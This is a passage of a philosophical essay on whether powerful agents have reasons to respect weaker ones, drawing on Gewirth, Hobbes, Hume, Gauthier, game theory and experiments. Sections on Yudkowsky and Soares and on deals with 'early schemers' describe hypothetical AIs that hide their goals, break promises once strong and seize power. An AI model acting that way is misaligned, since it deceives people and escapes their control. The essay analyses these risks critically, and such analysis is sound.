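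Gewirth would answer that the alarm matters for only one of the burglar's purposes, while freedom and well-being matter for all of them. *Gewirth's Argument* (2019), a Pomona College ethics course handout, also lays out his indirect proof. Suppose the agent denies that others ought to leave its freedom and well-being alone. Then others may take them away, so it is permissible for the agent to lack them. But the agent has already accepted that it must have them, which looks like a contradiction.

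"I must have freedom" in step 2 and "Others may take it away" contradict each other only if both are about what is permissible. But the first is about what the agent needs, while the second is about what rules allow. A mouse must avoid the cat to live, yet the cat may be breaking no rule by chasing it. The agent's need for freedom is more general than the burglar's need for a silent alarm, but it is still a need, and Gewirth has not shown that an agent with needs has to believe in any rules.

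Step 4 restates step 3 in the language of rights. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth stresses that the claim is still only prudential at this stage and becomes moral only when the agent grants the same rights to others, which happens in step 5. In a passage that Bauhn quotes, Gewirth argues that the agent takes being an agent with purposes as a sufficient reason for claiming its rights, so it must accept the same claim for every such agent.

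A powerful agent might object to step 5 that it claims its rights because it is exceptionally intelligent, not because it has purposes. Gewirth answered that the agent would still need freedom and well-being if it were stupid, so it would still have to claim the rights. This answer seems good if one accepts step 3. The agent's greater power doesn't exempt it at this point, because its claim never depended on its rank.

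### From my freedom to yours

The disputed step is easier to see in symbols. Write R(x, y) for "agent x has a reason to protect agent y's freedom". Reflection on my own purposes establishes R(me, me). Since nothing about me was special in the reasoning, I must accept the general version:

R(x, x) for every agent x.

This means only that every agent has a reason to protect its own freedom. To show that I must value your freedom, we need

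R(x, y) for every pair of agents x and y.

Agreeing that another agent has reason to pursue its preferences does not commit an agent to helping it. Two chess players can each agree that the other has every reason to try to win, without either having to help the other.

In step 3, my claim is addressed to other people, so it has the form R(y, me) for every agent y. Generalising that claim from me to everyone gives the second statement, so Gewirth does not simply confuse the two statements. Toddington quotes Gewirth's division of the argument into three stages, in which the agent first judges its freedom and well-being good, then claims rights to them, and finally extends the rights to others. The gap is between the first two stages. Once the agent claims the rights, consistency requires it to extend them to others.

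Williams made much the same criticism. I may want other people not to interfere with me, and do what I can to stop them, without supposing that they have a reason to obey me. To suppose that, I would need to think of myself as making rules for everyone, and wanting my freedom does not commit me to doing so. A top agent has particularly little use for such rules, since it can protect its freedom without anyone's cooperation.

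The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts one large monograph and three collections of comments and criticism on Gewirth's argument. Defenders still hold that an agent who refuses to claim rights contradicts itself. But if a critic can give a consistent account of what the burglar and the mouse are thinking, it is hard to see where the contradiction is.

### Korsgaard and public reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone can require me to admit that your desires are reasons for you, just as mine are for me, but cannot require me to share your reasons. She responds by denying that reasons were ever private. If she is right, no reason counts only for me, so nobody has to explain how I get from my reasons to yours.

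Korsgaard models reasons on language. Following Wittgenstein, who argued that no word could have a meaning only one person could understand, she holds that reasons are things people can share. If I call your name in the street, you can still walk on, but no longer as if you had heard nothing, because you cannot hear a language you know as mere noise. Similarly, she thinks that when you ask a man who is tormenting you how he would like it, he can hardly fail to recognise a reason in what you say. She extends this to animals, whose cries she thinks are also more than mere noise.

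This is a good description of how people normally treat each other, but someone can understand a reason without acting on it. A general who intercepts the enemy's orders understands perfectly why the enemy wants the bridge, and blows it up for that reason. A reason is private in the sense that matters here if only some people have it, even though everyone can understand it.

Korsgaard also thinks that valuing humanity is part of being an agent who acts for reasons. David Enoch replied in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that somebody might then ask why he should be an agent. He could be a "shmagent", who does everything agents do except what Korsgaard's definition adds. In a similar exchange with Pearce, a commenter admitted that he had enjoyed burning ants as a boy and said he would refuse to have his brain rewired to feel their pain. He said that if this made him irrational, he did not see why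 he should want to be rational.

Pearce compared a boy who burns ants to someone who refuses to learn quantum physics. The comparison is not quite fair, because someone ignorant of physics will fail at some of the things he tries to do, such as building a transistor, while the boy can burn ants without feeling their pain.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes the example of Clippy. He argues that, at least in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts hardly any limit on which final goals it could have. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

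He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out an agent that is highly intelligent and indifferent to others.

Bostrom gives three replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and be motivated to do it. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs made it want. High intelligence might not lead to those beliefs in the first place. Or a machine could be so unlike a human that it plans superbly without having anything we would call beliefs or desires. None of these replies depends on David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire, which would answer the objection on its own.

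Bostrom also leaves room for Pearce's sense of rationality. He quotes Parfit's case of a man who cares about his future normally, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may still be perfectly skilled at planning around his preferences. Sharon Street went further in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), arguing that if the man's values really were coherent, he would be making no mistake by his own standards, and there would be no other standards he had to meet.

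In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the narrow skill of pursuing given goals, whereas predictions that machines will outstrip humans rely on general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on goals. This is a fair warning against changing the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through an argument. But an agent can reflect on a goal without giving it up. If Clippy considered whether to make paperclips, it would probably judge each option by how many paperclips would result.

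One of Pearce's allies suggested that minds like Clippy are rare, as idiot savants are among people. This may be true, and it would matter a great deal for predicting what a powerful agent will want. But even if such minds are rare, a single possible exception would refute the threshold claim.

### Whether power brings rationality

Suppose one of the arguments succeeds after all, and full rationality includes concern for others. Then every fully rational agent must have that concern, however weak the agent is. A chipmunk that reasoned well enough would have to give weight to the preferences of both stronger and weaker chipmunks, whatever its own rank. The threshold claim would also require a second premise, that every agent above some rank is fully rational and acts accordingly.

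This premise is false among the agents we know, because they can have power without reasoning well. A bull can overpower a person who reasons far better than it does. A child who inherits a throne may command an army before he can read. In Pearce's example, Jane has power over her slaves because the law and the militia support her, and she would have it whether or not she reasoned well.

The premise may not hold even among the most powerful agents. Competition among them probably favours those that predict and plan well, but that is rationality in the thin sense, which Clippy has. It is much less clear that competition favours the kind Pearce has in mind. Suppose two equally skilful agents each start with 100 units and can earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other gives half of each year's earnings to weaker agents and reinvests the rest. After twenty years, the first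 has about 670 units and the second about 265. The generous agent may get something in return, such as allies, but then that return is what keeps it near the top.

*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted online, claims that a system that can improve itself will inevitably see that humans are valuable and preserve them, because it must be good at recognising patterns of every kind, including ethical ones. Its evidence includes the fact that bees and engineers both use hexagons, which enclose a given area with little material. But hexagons are useful for storing almost anything, and an agent could recognise this without learning whether it should spare others.

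Pearce offered a better reason to expect a link. He assumed that superintelligent agents would be far better than humans at taking other perspectives, as an extension of the mind-reading ability that helped drive human evolution. An agent that wants to get its way needs to predict others, and imagining their situation from the inside may help. But a confidence trickster also imagines his victims' perspective, in order to work out which lies they will believe. If imagining their distress interfered with his work, he would have a reason to do it less. A top agent would need a detailed understanding of other minds even less, because it can get its way without outwitting them.

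Pearce did not think that power guaranteed insight. He conceded that one can imagine "narrow" superintelligences that turn cows and humans into paperclips without understanding what this is like for them. He would say that such a machine was not fully rational, but it could still be the most powerful agent and destroy the weaker ones.

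## Contracts between unequal agents

If reason alone does not make the strong respect the weak, an agreement might. khafra pointed to enforceable contracts, but no court can punish the strongest agent for breaking one. A weaker party therefore needs to know when a stronger one would keep its word without enforcement.

### Hobbes and rough equality

Thomas Hobbes thought that people make peace because none of them is strong enough to do without it. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that although some men are stronger or cleverer than others, even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

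This equality is in how dangerous people are to each other, not in their worth. Two men who want the same field can each hope to get it, and each is safer if he attacks first, so life without a government is miserable for everyone. Even the strongest man has a reason, if the others do the same, to give up his freedom to take whatever he can. They therefore set up an external enforcer, the sovereign, which is a ruler or assembly with enough power to punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

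In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes adds that everyone should acknowledge everyone else as an equal. If nature made men equal, they should admit it, and even if it did not, they should act as if it had, because men who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. This second argument doesn't require equal strength, but the weaker side must be able to inflict serious losses in a war. Fifty proud men in a castle may get good terms from an army of a thousand if the army would lose two hundred soldiers storming the walls. Their pride will gain them little if the army has cannon and can take the castle with few losses.

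### The Foole

Earlier in chapter 15, Hobbes considers a character he calls the Foole, who agrees that breaking a covenant is unjust but asks whether it might still be reasonable when it benefits him. The Foole is thinking particularly of a benefit so great that the breaker no longer has to fear "the power of other men". In other words, he asks why someone should keep a promise if breaking it would make him a top agent.

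Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other side has already done its part or where some power can enforce the agreement. He argues first that we should judge an action by what the agent could foresee. A man who bets his house on a horse has acted foolishly even if the horse wins. Second, nobody can defend himself alone in a state of war, so everyone needs allies. Someone who breaks his word and thinks it reasonable can join or stay in an alliance only if the others misjudge him, and he cannot count on their mistakes. Hobbes gives a similar answer about a rebel who seizes a throne. The rebel could not reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to overthrow him.

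Hobbes tells the Foole to keep his agreements because others may expel him if he cheats, which is good advice for most people. Suppose a man can gain 50 by cheating, and his place in society is worth 1,000 to him. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the others will find out and expel him, his expected loss is 100, which is more than he would gain, so he should keep his word. But if he would no longer need the others after cheating, he loses nothing by being expelled, and the chance of detection doesn't matter. The Foole was asking about such a man, but Hobbes's reply assumes that the man will still need allies.

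Hobbes seems to accept this conclusion in chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*. There he derives God's right to rule from irresistible power, and explicitly not from having created us. Ordinary men needed a pact because none could rule the rest by force. Hobbes writes that if one man had been irresistibly powerful, there would have been no reason why he should not rule everyone at his own discretion. His example is the Book of Job, where God answers Job's complaints by citing his own power, not anything Job has done wrong.

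Hobbes's sovereign does not make a contract with his subjects either, since they covenant only with each other. But he has power only because they obey him, so he has reasons God lacks for keeping them alive and working.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that justice exists only because it is useful. By justice he mainly meant rules about property and promises. People don't need such rules for air, which is plentiful, and they stop following them after a shipwreck, when they grab whatever will save their lives.

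Hume then imagined rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property rights against us. They would have to hand over anything we wanted. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", he wrote.

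Humanity in this sense is a kind of concern, so it protects the creatures only if those above them feel it. Hume could rely on it because he was writing about human beings. A top agent without this feeling would have no reason to be gentle and, by Hume's account, no duty of justice either. This is harsher than it may look, because the creatures are rational. They could understand a contract and would presumably keep it, but they have nothing to bargain with.

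Hume says that we are plainly in this position towards animals, but he is more careful about people. He says Europeans were so far ahead of American Indians that they were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position, and abandoned both justice and humanity towards them. He also says that men acting together are strong enough to subjugate women, but women can commonly break up this alliance by winning some of the men over. Weak agents can therefore do better than their own strength would suggest when there are several strong agents to divide, but they can't use this strategy against a single top agent.

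### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Hobbes told the Foole that if he broke his agreements, he would probably be found out. In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) tried to give him a better reason to keep them. Gauthier thought that a self-interested agent should become the kind of agent that keeps fair agreements, even when it would gain more by cheating.

He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most, given what the others do. A constrained maximiser cooperates only with those it expects to cooperate in return, and only if the terms are roughly fair and it does better than it would if nobody cooperated. Its advantage is that other constrained maximisers are willing to deal with it.

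Suppose two agents meet once and each can either cooperate or cheat. An agent gets 1 if it exploits a partner who cooperates, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does, and 0 if its partner exploits it. Cheating pays more whatever the other agent does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Agents in Gauthier's version are translucent, meaning that others can guess their disposition better than chance but not perfectly. Three numbers then matter:

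- p is the chance that two constrained agents who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained agent who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise it and is exploited.
- r is the share of constrained agents in the population.

Every agent can expect 1/3 to begin with. A constrained agent gains 1/3 when it cooperates with another and loses 1/3 when it is exploited, while a straightforward agent gains 2/3 when it exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are therefore

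constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The first is larger when

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, for example, the constrained agent expects about 0.43 and the straightforward one 0.40. If only one agent in ten is constrained, p must be more than eleven times q.

The condition becomes much harder to meet for an agent that does well without agreements. Write u for its payoff when nobody cooperates and c for its payoff when both do. The condition is now

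p/q > [r(1 − u) + (1 − r)u] / [r(c − u)].

If u rises from 1/3 to 0.6 while c stays at 2/3 and r at 1/2, the figure rises from 3 to 15. Even if this agent always recognised a partner, cheats would have to exploit it in fewer than one in fifteen of their meetings for cooperation to be worthwhile. Cooperation now adds only about 0.07 to what the agent could have got anyway, which hardly makes up for the risk and the lost chances to cheat.

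A strong agent may also lose less when someone cheats it. If being exploited left it with 0.5 instead of 0, the figure would fall from 15 to 7.5. But once u reaches c, the agent gains nothing from cooperating, and constraint is not worthwhile however well the agent recognises partners. A top agent that can take by force whatever an agreement would bring is in this position.

Gauthier's argument has other difficulties, even for equals. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that it applies only to one agent entering a population that follows fixed rules instead of choosing rationally. The calculation above takes r as given, but if everyone else is choosing a disposition too, r depends on what they choose. A constrained maximiser would have nobody to cooperate with in a population where everyone else is a straightforward maximiser.

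Parfit raised a different problem. It can be rational to acquire a disposition but not to act on it. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, a constrained agent might have been right to become trustworthy and still have no reason to keep a promise once its partner has delivered. Gauthier thought that a rational disposition makes the actions it leads to rational. If he is wrong, the agent needs some way to prevent itself from changing its mind, and the stronger it is, the fewer obstacles it will face to breaking its promise.

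### Masters and slaves

The parties' starting positions also largely determine what the weak get from an agreement. Gauthier imagines masters who keep slaves by force, then realise that force is expensive and that both sides would gain if the slaves served willingly.

Suppose the slaves grow crops worth 100. The masters give them 10 to live on, spend 30 on guards and keep 60. The masters then offer to dismiss the guards and give the slaves 25, which leaves 75 for themselves. Both sides gain 15. But once the guards have gone, the former slaves see no reason to keep handing over 75, because they accepted those terms only because of the guards.

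Gauthier concluded that fair procedures give an impartial outcome "only from an impartial initial position", as Lehning quotes him in *Right Constraints?*. Gauthier therefore requires bargaining to start from a position in which nobody has made himself better off by making others worse off. He calls this requirement the proviso, and takes it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who thought that anyone who takes land should leave enough, and as good, for others. The proviso would rule out the masters' gains from slavery before the bargaining began. But as Lehning points out, the agreement then rests on rights instead of creating them. We still have to ask why the masters would accept a proviso that protects the slaves.

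The economist James Buchanan did not think stronger agents had to respect the preferences of weaker ones. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he starts the bargaining from whatever people would hold after fighting and defending themselves without any agreement. He accepted that if the parties were very unequal, the contract might look like slavery, with the weak working for the strong and keeping a little more than bare subsistence. The philosopher David Gauthier rejects this starting point. He also rejects one suggested by the economist John Harsanyi, which is based on the threats each side could make against the other.

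The disagreement seems to depend on whether the masters can bring back the guards. If they cannot, Gauthier is right that the agreement will collapse. If they can bring them back whenever they like, the former slaves are choosing between 25 under the agreement and 10 under the guards, and will probably keep working. The unfair agreement is then stable because one side is so much stronger. In some contract theories, the bargainers don't know how strong they are. Gauthier's bargainers do, so a master has no reason to bargain as if he might be a slave.

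### Those with nothing to offer

The slaves can at least offer their labour, but someone who can neither help nor harm the others has no place in a contract for mutual advantage. Gauthier accepted this, and wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Many of his critics thought this was a good reason to reject the theory.

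The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on how other people have organized society. Someone who cannot read may be valuable in a farming village but unemployable in a city of offices. If the strong choose how society is organized, they also determine who can contribute. Buchanan concluded that people's basic claims should not depend on their bargaining power. This is a serious criticism of contracts as a theory of justice, but it doesn't give strong agents a reason to give up an arrangement they prefer so that weaker agents can contribute.

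Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories confuse those who make the rules with those the rules are for. A cow cannot bargain, but someone else can represent her interests. Nussbaum gives up mutual advantage as the reason for cooperating and relies instead on people's compassion and their wish to live justly with others. She may well be right that people have these motives, but her theory then assumes concern for others, which Gauthier was trying to do without.

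In *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf defended mutual advantage by arguing that it need not reserve its benefits for those who contribute. Suppose three farmers each gain 5 sacks of grain a year from working together, and have a rule that each must give 1 sack to a neighbour too ill to work. The farmers stop working with anyone who doesn't give. Each prefers giving up 1 sack to losing 5, so the rule is self-enforcing as long as they keep dealing with each other, even if none of them cares about the neighbour.

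The ill neighbour is much better off in this village than Gauthier's critics would predict. But a rule of giving her nothing would be self-enforcing too, so mutual advantage allows the farmers to include her but does not require them to. A farmer who could work his land just as well alone would also lose nothing by keeping his sack.

### Agents that read each other's code

Gauthier's agents have to guess whom they can trust, though they might be able to check if they were computer programs. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, studies games where each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

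Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma above submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2/3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program cheats, and the player who switched gets at most 1/3. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, which makes their deal binding even if there is no court to enforce it and they never meet again.

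This simple program would not cooperate with a copy of itself that contained one extra comma. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a less strict program, FairBot, in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Researchers at their institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed FairBot to cooperate if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

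Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this much, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot cooperates when it finds that proof.

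The researchers also designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs like FairBot but cheats some programs that would cooperate with it anyway. A weak agent that promises to cooperate whatever happens may therefore get nothing in return, even from an agent that can make binding deals.

Tennenholtz's general result is that such programs can produce a pair of payoffs if and only if some way of playing the game yields it and each player gets at least its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The programs enforce the deal by imposing the harshest possible punishment on any player that departs from it, and this punishment cannot push a player below its security level.

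Suppose a mill owner can guarantee herself 8 and a farmer can guarantee himself 1, but together they can produce 12. They could agree on any division that gives her at least 8 and him at least 1, so the farmer may get anything from 1 to 4. Because their programs can read each other's code, the division is binding and neither has to trust the other, but the programs do not determine which division they choose. If the owner then buys a machine that lets her guarantee herself 11, the farmer can get no more than 1. If she could guarantee herself all 12, for instance by seizing his grain, she would have no reason to make a deal and he would get nothing.

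### A promise made before a shift in power

The weaker side might do better to bargain before the other side becomes too strong. The political scientist James Fearon explained the difficulty with this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose a declining kingdom and a rising one share a valley that yields 100 a year, and only the next two years matter. If the declining kingdom fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole valley for both years, and the war costs each side 20. It can therefore expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120.

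If the declining kingdom keeps the peace, the rising kingdom can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year the rising kingdom will be so strong that it will have to leave the declining kingdom only 10. The total of 110 is less than the declining kingdom expects from war, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a peaceful division of the 200, with 130 for the declining kingdom and 70 for the rising one, which can expect only 40 from the war. But the rising kingdom would have to hand over at least 30 next year, when nobody could make it do so. It ends up worse off because it cannot make a promise that others can believe.

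Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same problem for a young AI that people could still shut down but that might grow into a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. The AI doesn't care what humans want, but it offers to use a good part of the universe's resources to give them a wonderful future if they let it grow. They argue that people should refuse, because the AI would have no reason to keep its side of the deal once it was strong, and probably would not value keeping promises for its own sake.

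They then suppose that the AI could bind itself, which makes their case harder to argue. In their scenario, a reckless developer is two months from building a second AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI, so both sides badly want a deal. But people still couldn't tell an AI that had really bound itself from one that was lying or mistaken about its future self. The first AI could give them tools for checking its code, but they couldn't be sure of the tools either. It might even keep promises only to those who could tell whether it had really bound itself.

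They compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If the buyer cannot tell them apart, the car is worth buying only if the chance that it works is above 80 per cent. If the dealers can tell that he doesn't know about cars, they will bring out the broken ones.

One might object that desperate people should accept much worse odds. If the second AI would certainly kill everyone, even a 10 per cent chance that the first would keep its word seems better than nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI has no reason to keep its word if it knows people will release it whatever the odds. This is a good answer for an AI that keeps promises only when doing so affects its release. It does not apply to an AI that would keep them anyway, so the odds depend on how common such AIs are.

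Another objection is that people often do keep promises to those who can no longer hurt them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters, but also Europeans who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could not resist. They explain honour as an evolutionary shortcut, because a dislike of cheating evolved more easily than the ability to calculate when one's reputation was at stake. They doubt that training an AI would produce the same shortcut, or that it would survive as the AI grew, noting that most adults do not feel bound by what they promised at the age of four.

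This part of their case is a prediction about how AIs will turn out, and one could reasonably be more hopeful, since AIs learn from a great deal of human writing about promises. Even a slight attachment to promises might be enough if people asked for very little. An AI that valued keeping its word as much as one millionth of its resources would give up half a millionth of them to keep it. But an AI with no such attachment would not give up even that, and being strong would not make it value promises.

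Some deals avoid the problem by having the AI do its part while it is still weak. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris discuss paying AIs to cooperate with people when the AIs have goals of their own but could not yet seize power. For example, an AI might reveal what it really wants and be paid later. It then has to trust the humans not to keep the money. But humans are not top agents, so they could give the money to a trustee whom a court would punish for failing to pay.

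## Repeated dealing and dependence on weaker agents

A trustee is useful only if a court can punish him, and no court can punish the strongest agent. But people keep many promises that no court would enforce, because they expect to deal with each other again. A greengrocer who sells rotten apples to a regular customer makes a little extra today and loses her business for years. A strong agent might avoid taking advantage of a weaker one for the same reason, if it repeatedly wants something from that agent.

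### When it pays to leave something

The villagers on a baron's land tend an orchard that yields 5 casks of cider every autumn, and they give him 3. They could not stop him from taking all 5. But if he did, they would see no point in looking after the trees, and from then on he would get only 1 cask a year.

Let δ be the baron's discount factor. Taking 3 casks every year is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

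Taking all 5 this year and getting 1 in every later year is worth

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The same steps work for other numbers. If the baron gets T by taking everything now, R a year by showing restraint, and P a year once he has taken everything, restraint pays when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the original numbers, the baron gains 2 casks once by seizing the cider and loses 2 casks in every later year. Suppose his own servants could produce 2.9 casks a year from the orchard without the villagers. He would then lose only 0.1 casks a year by seizing the cider, and the threshold discount factor would rise to 2 / 2.1, or about 0.95. A baron with a discount factor of 0.9 would have left the villagers their share before, but now he takes it. If his servants could produce 3 casks or more a year, the threshold would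 be at least 1, and he would take everything however patient he was.

The baron can overpower the villagers equally easily in all these cases, but the more he needs them, the worse off they can make him afterwards.

The discount factor must also account for the chance that the relationship will end. If the baron values next year's cider at 0.9 times this year's but has a 20 per cent chance of moving to another castle, next year's cider counts for only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A known final year is worse, because the baron will take everything that autumn and the villagers, expecting this, will not tend the trees that year. He then has nothing to lose by taking everything the year before, and so on back to the present. A strong agent that knows exactly when it will stop needing the weak may therefore have no reason to spare them even now.

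### The folk theorem

The orchard is a simple case of the folk theorem, which applies to agents that play the same game repeatedly with no fixed end. If they are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each of them more than its security level. They all keep to an agreed plan, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that agent down to its security level until it has lost more than it gained by departing.

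Strictly, the minimum is the lowest payoff that the others can force on an agent that responds as well as it can. When there are only two players and they can randomize their choices, this equals the security level.

Repetition therefore allows much the same divisions as programs that can read each other's code, but it also requires patience, and more generous divisions require more of it. Suppose the mill owner can guarantee herself 8 a year and can produce 12 a year with a farmer. She could keep all 12 in any one year by cheating him, but he would then never work with her again. If their agreement gives him 2, she keeps her word with a discount factor of 0.5 or more. If it gives him 3.5, she needs 3.5 / 4, or about 0.88. She would never keep an agreement that gave him 4, because it would leave her with 8, which she can get without him.

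A high security level for the stronger agent thus reduces the most that a weaker agent can get, and makes it harder to hold the stronger one to any particular share. But even a low security level does not guarantee the weaker agent much, because the folk theorem shows only that restraint is possible between patient agents. It allows a division that gives the farmer nearly 4, but also one that gives him barely more than he could get alone.

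### Workers who can't afford to quit

The baron loses cider only if the villagers neglect the trees. Ertürk (2016), in *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure*, gives the example of an undocumented day labourer whose employer cheats him of his wages and who cannot realistically go to court. Suppose she promised him 10 a day and pays 4, and the best job he could find elsewhere pays 3. He would lose 1 a day by quitting, so he will probably come back the next morning, and she can cheat him again.

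In this case, repeated dealing only gives the employer more opportunities to cheat. Ertürk starts from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can punish the other by refusing to cooperate. But if refusing would leave the weaker side worse off than being exploited, its threat to refuse is not credible. The game then becomes Chicken, in which one side can exploit the other indefinitely in equilibrium.

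The employer may still prefer to treat the labourer fairly, because the two spend less on haggling and supervision if they trust each other. In Ertürk's basic model, the stronger side cooperates when its gain from mutual cooperation is larger than the costs it could push onto the weaker side. If cooperation is worth 7 to each of them, an employer who could shift costs of 5 onto the labourer will cooperate, but one who could shift 9 will not. Shifting the 9 leaves her 2 better off than cooperating would, and leaves him 16 worse off.

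### Experiments with unequal players

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studies how unequal players can be and still cooperate. In its game, each player receives some tokens every round and decides how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies each contribution by the contributor's productivity, and the players share the pot equally. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, each token a player contributes returns 0.8 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the partner gains 0.8.

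Suppose both players start each round with 50 tokens. A player who keeps them all gains 10 but loses the 40 that the partner would have provided in the next round. Full cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 10 / 40, or 0.25. If one player has 75 tokens and the other 25, the richer one gains 15 by keeping everything and loses only 20 in the next round, so the chance must be at least 15 / 20, or 0.75. If the richer player has more than 80 of the 100 tokens, full cooperation cannot last even if another round is certain. Hauser and colleagues prove that a wide class of such games has a limit on how unequal the players can be if full cooperation is to last.

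They then recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. The partners had either 50 tokens each or 75 and 25, and their productivities were either both 1.6, or 1.9 and 1.3. Pairs did best when the richer player was also the more productive one. In those pairs, most of the richer players gave the same proportion of their tokens as their partners did, giving 75 tokens, for example, when their partners gave 25. When the richer player was the less productive one, cooperation quickly broke down. In about an eighth of those rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 tokens and the richer player also gave 25, a third of the 75 available.

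The model predicts this difference. A rich player with a productivity of 1.9 gives up less than 4 units by contributing everything. With a productivity of 1.3, the player gives up about 26, while a partner with 25 tokens can provide at most about 24 in return. *The negative effects of inequality on Social Capital* (Xu, 2023) reviewed many other experiments and found that inequality generally undermines trust and discourages cooperation. It need not do so if the stronger side gives up little by cooperating. But the rich players here could only refuse to contribute. Unlike a baron who can take cider, they could not take their partners' tokens.

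Other experiments have looked at extortion, a strategy in which a player cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, but keeps most of the gains. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortioners earned more than each person they played against, but less than generous players did. People refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, even though this reduced their own earnings too.

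This changed when the researchers made one side stronger. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) divided 167 biology students into groups in which one "double player" played a prisoner's dilemma with each of two "single players" for 60 rounds. Two players who cooperated earned 30 cents each, and two who defected earned 10 each. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 50. Seventeen groups played only this game. The other 29 had a third single player, who earned nothing while waiting, and every ten rounds the double player could replace one of the two active single players with the one waiting. In the Max Planck Society's *A wolf in sheep's clothing*, Hilbe compares this to a boss who fires an employee and hires another.

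Only 1 of the 17 double players without this option became an extortioner, compared with 13 of the 29 who had it. Among those 29 groups, extortion made a large difference to what people earned per game:

| | Double player | Single players |
|---|---|---|
| 13 groups with an extortioner | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| 16 groups without one | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

The extortioners cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and their partners in 59 per cent. Few single players tried to resist, and those who did usually lost their place soon afterwards. Double players could replace a partner, so they lost little when any one partner refused to cooperate, and the baron's servants gave him a similar advantage in the orchard.

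Sixteen double players had the same power and did not use it this way. Ignorance probably does not explain this, because the vast majority of double players said in questionnaires that they knew they were in the stronger position. Some of these players, who were biology students, may have thought extortion was unfair, so their behavior does not show what an agent without that scruple would do.

The effect of resistance also depends on what the stronger side wants. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paid a bonus to whoever finished ahead. Extortioners then kept extorting even when their partners resisted. Refusing to cooperate hurts an extortioner who wants money, but much less one who mainly wants to finish ahead of the partner.

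### Somewhere else to go

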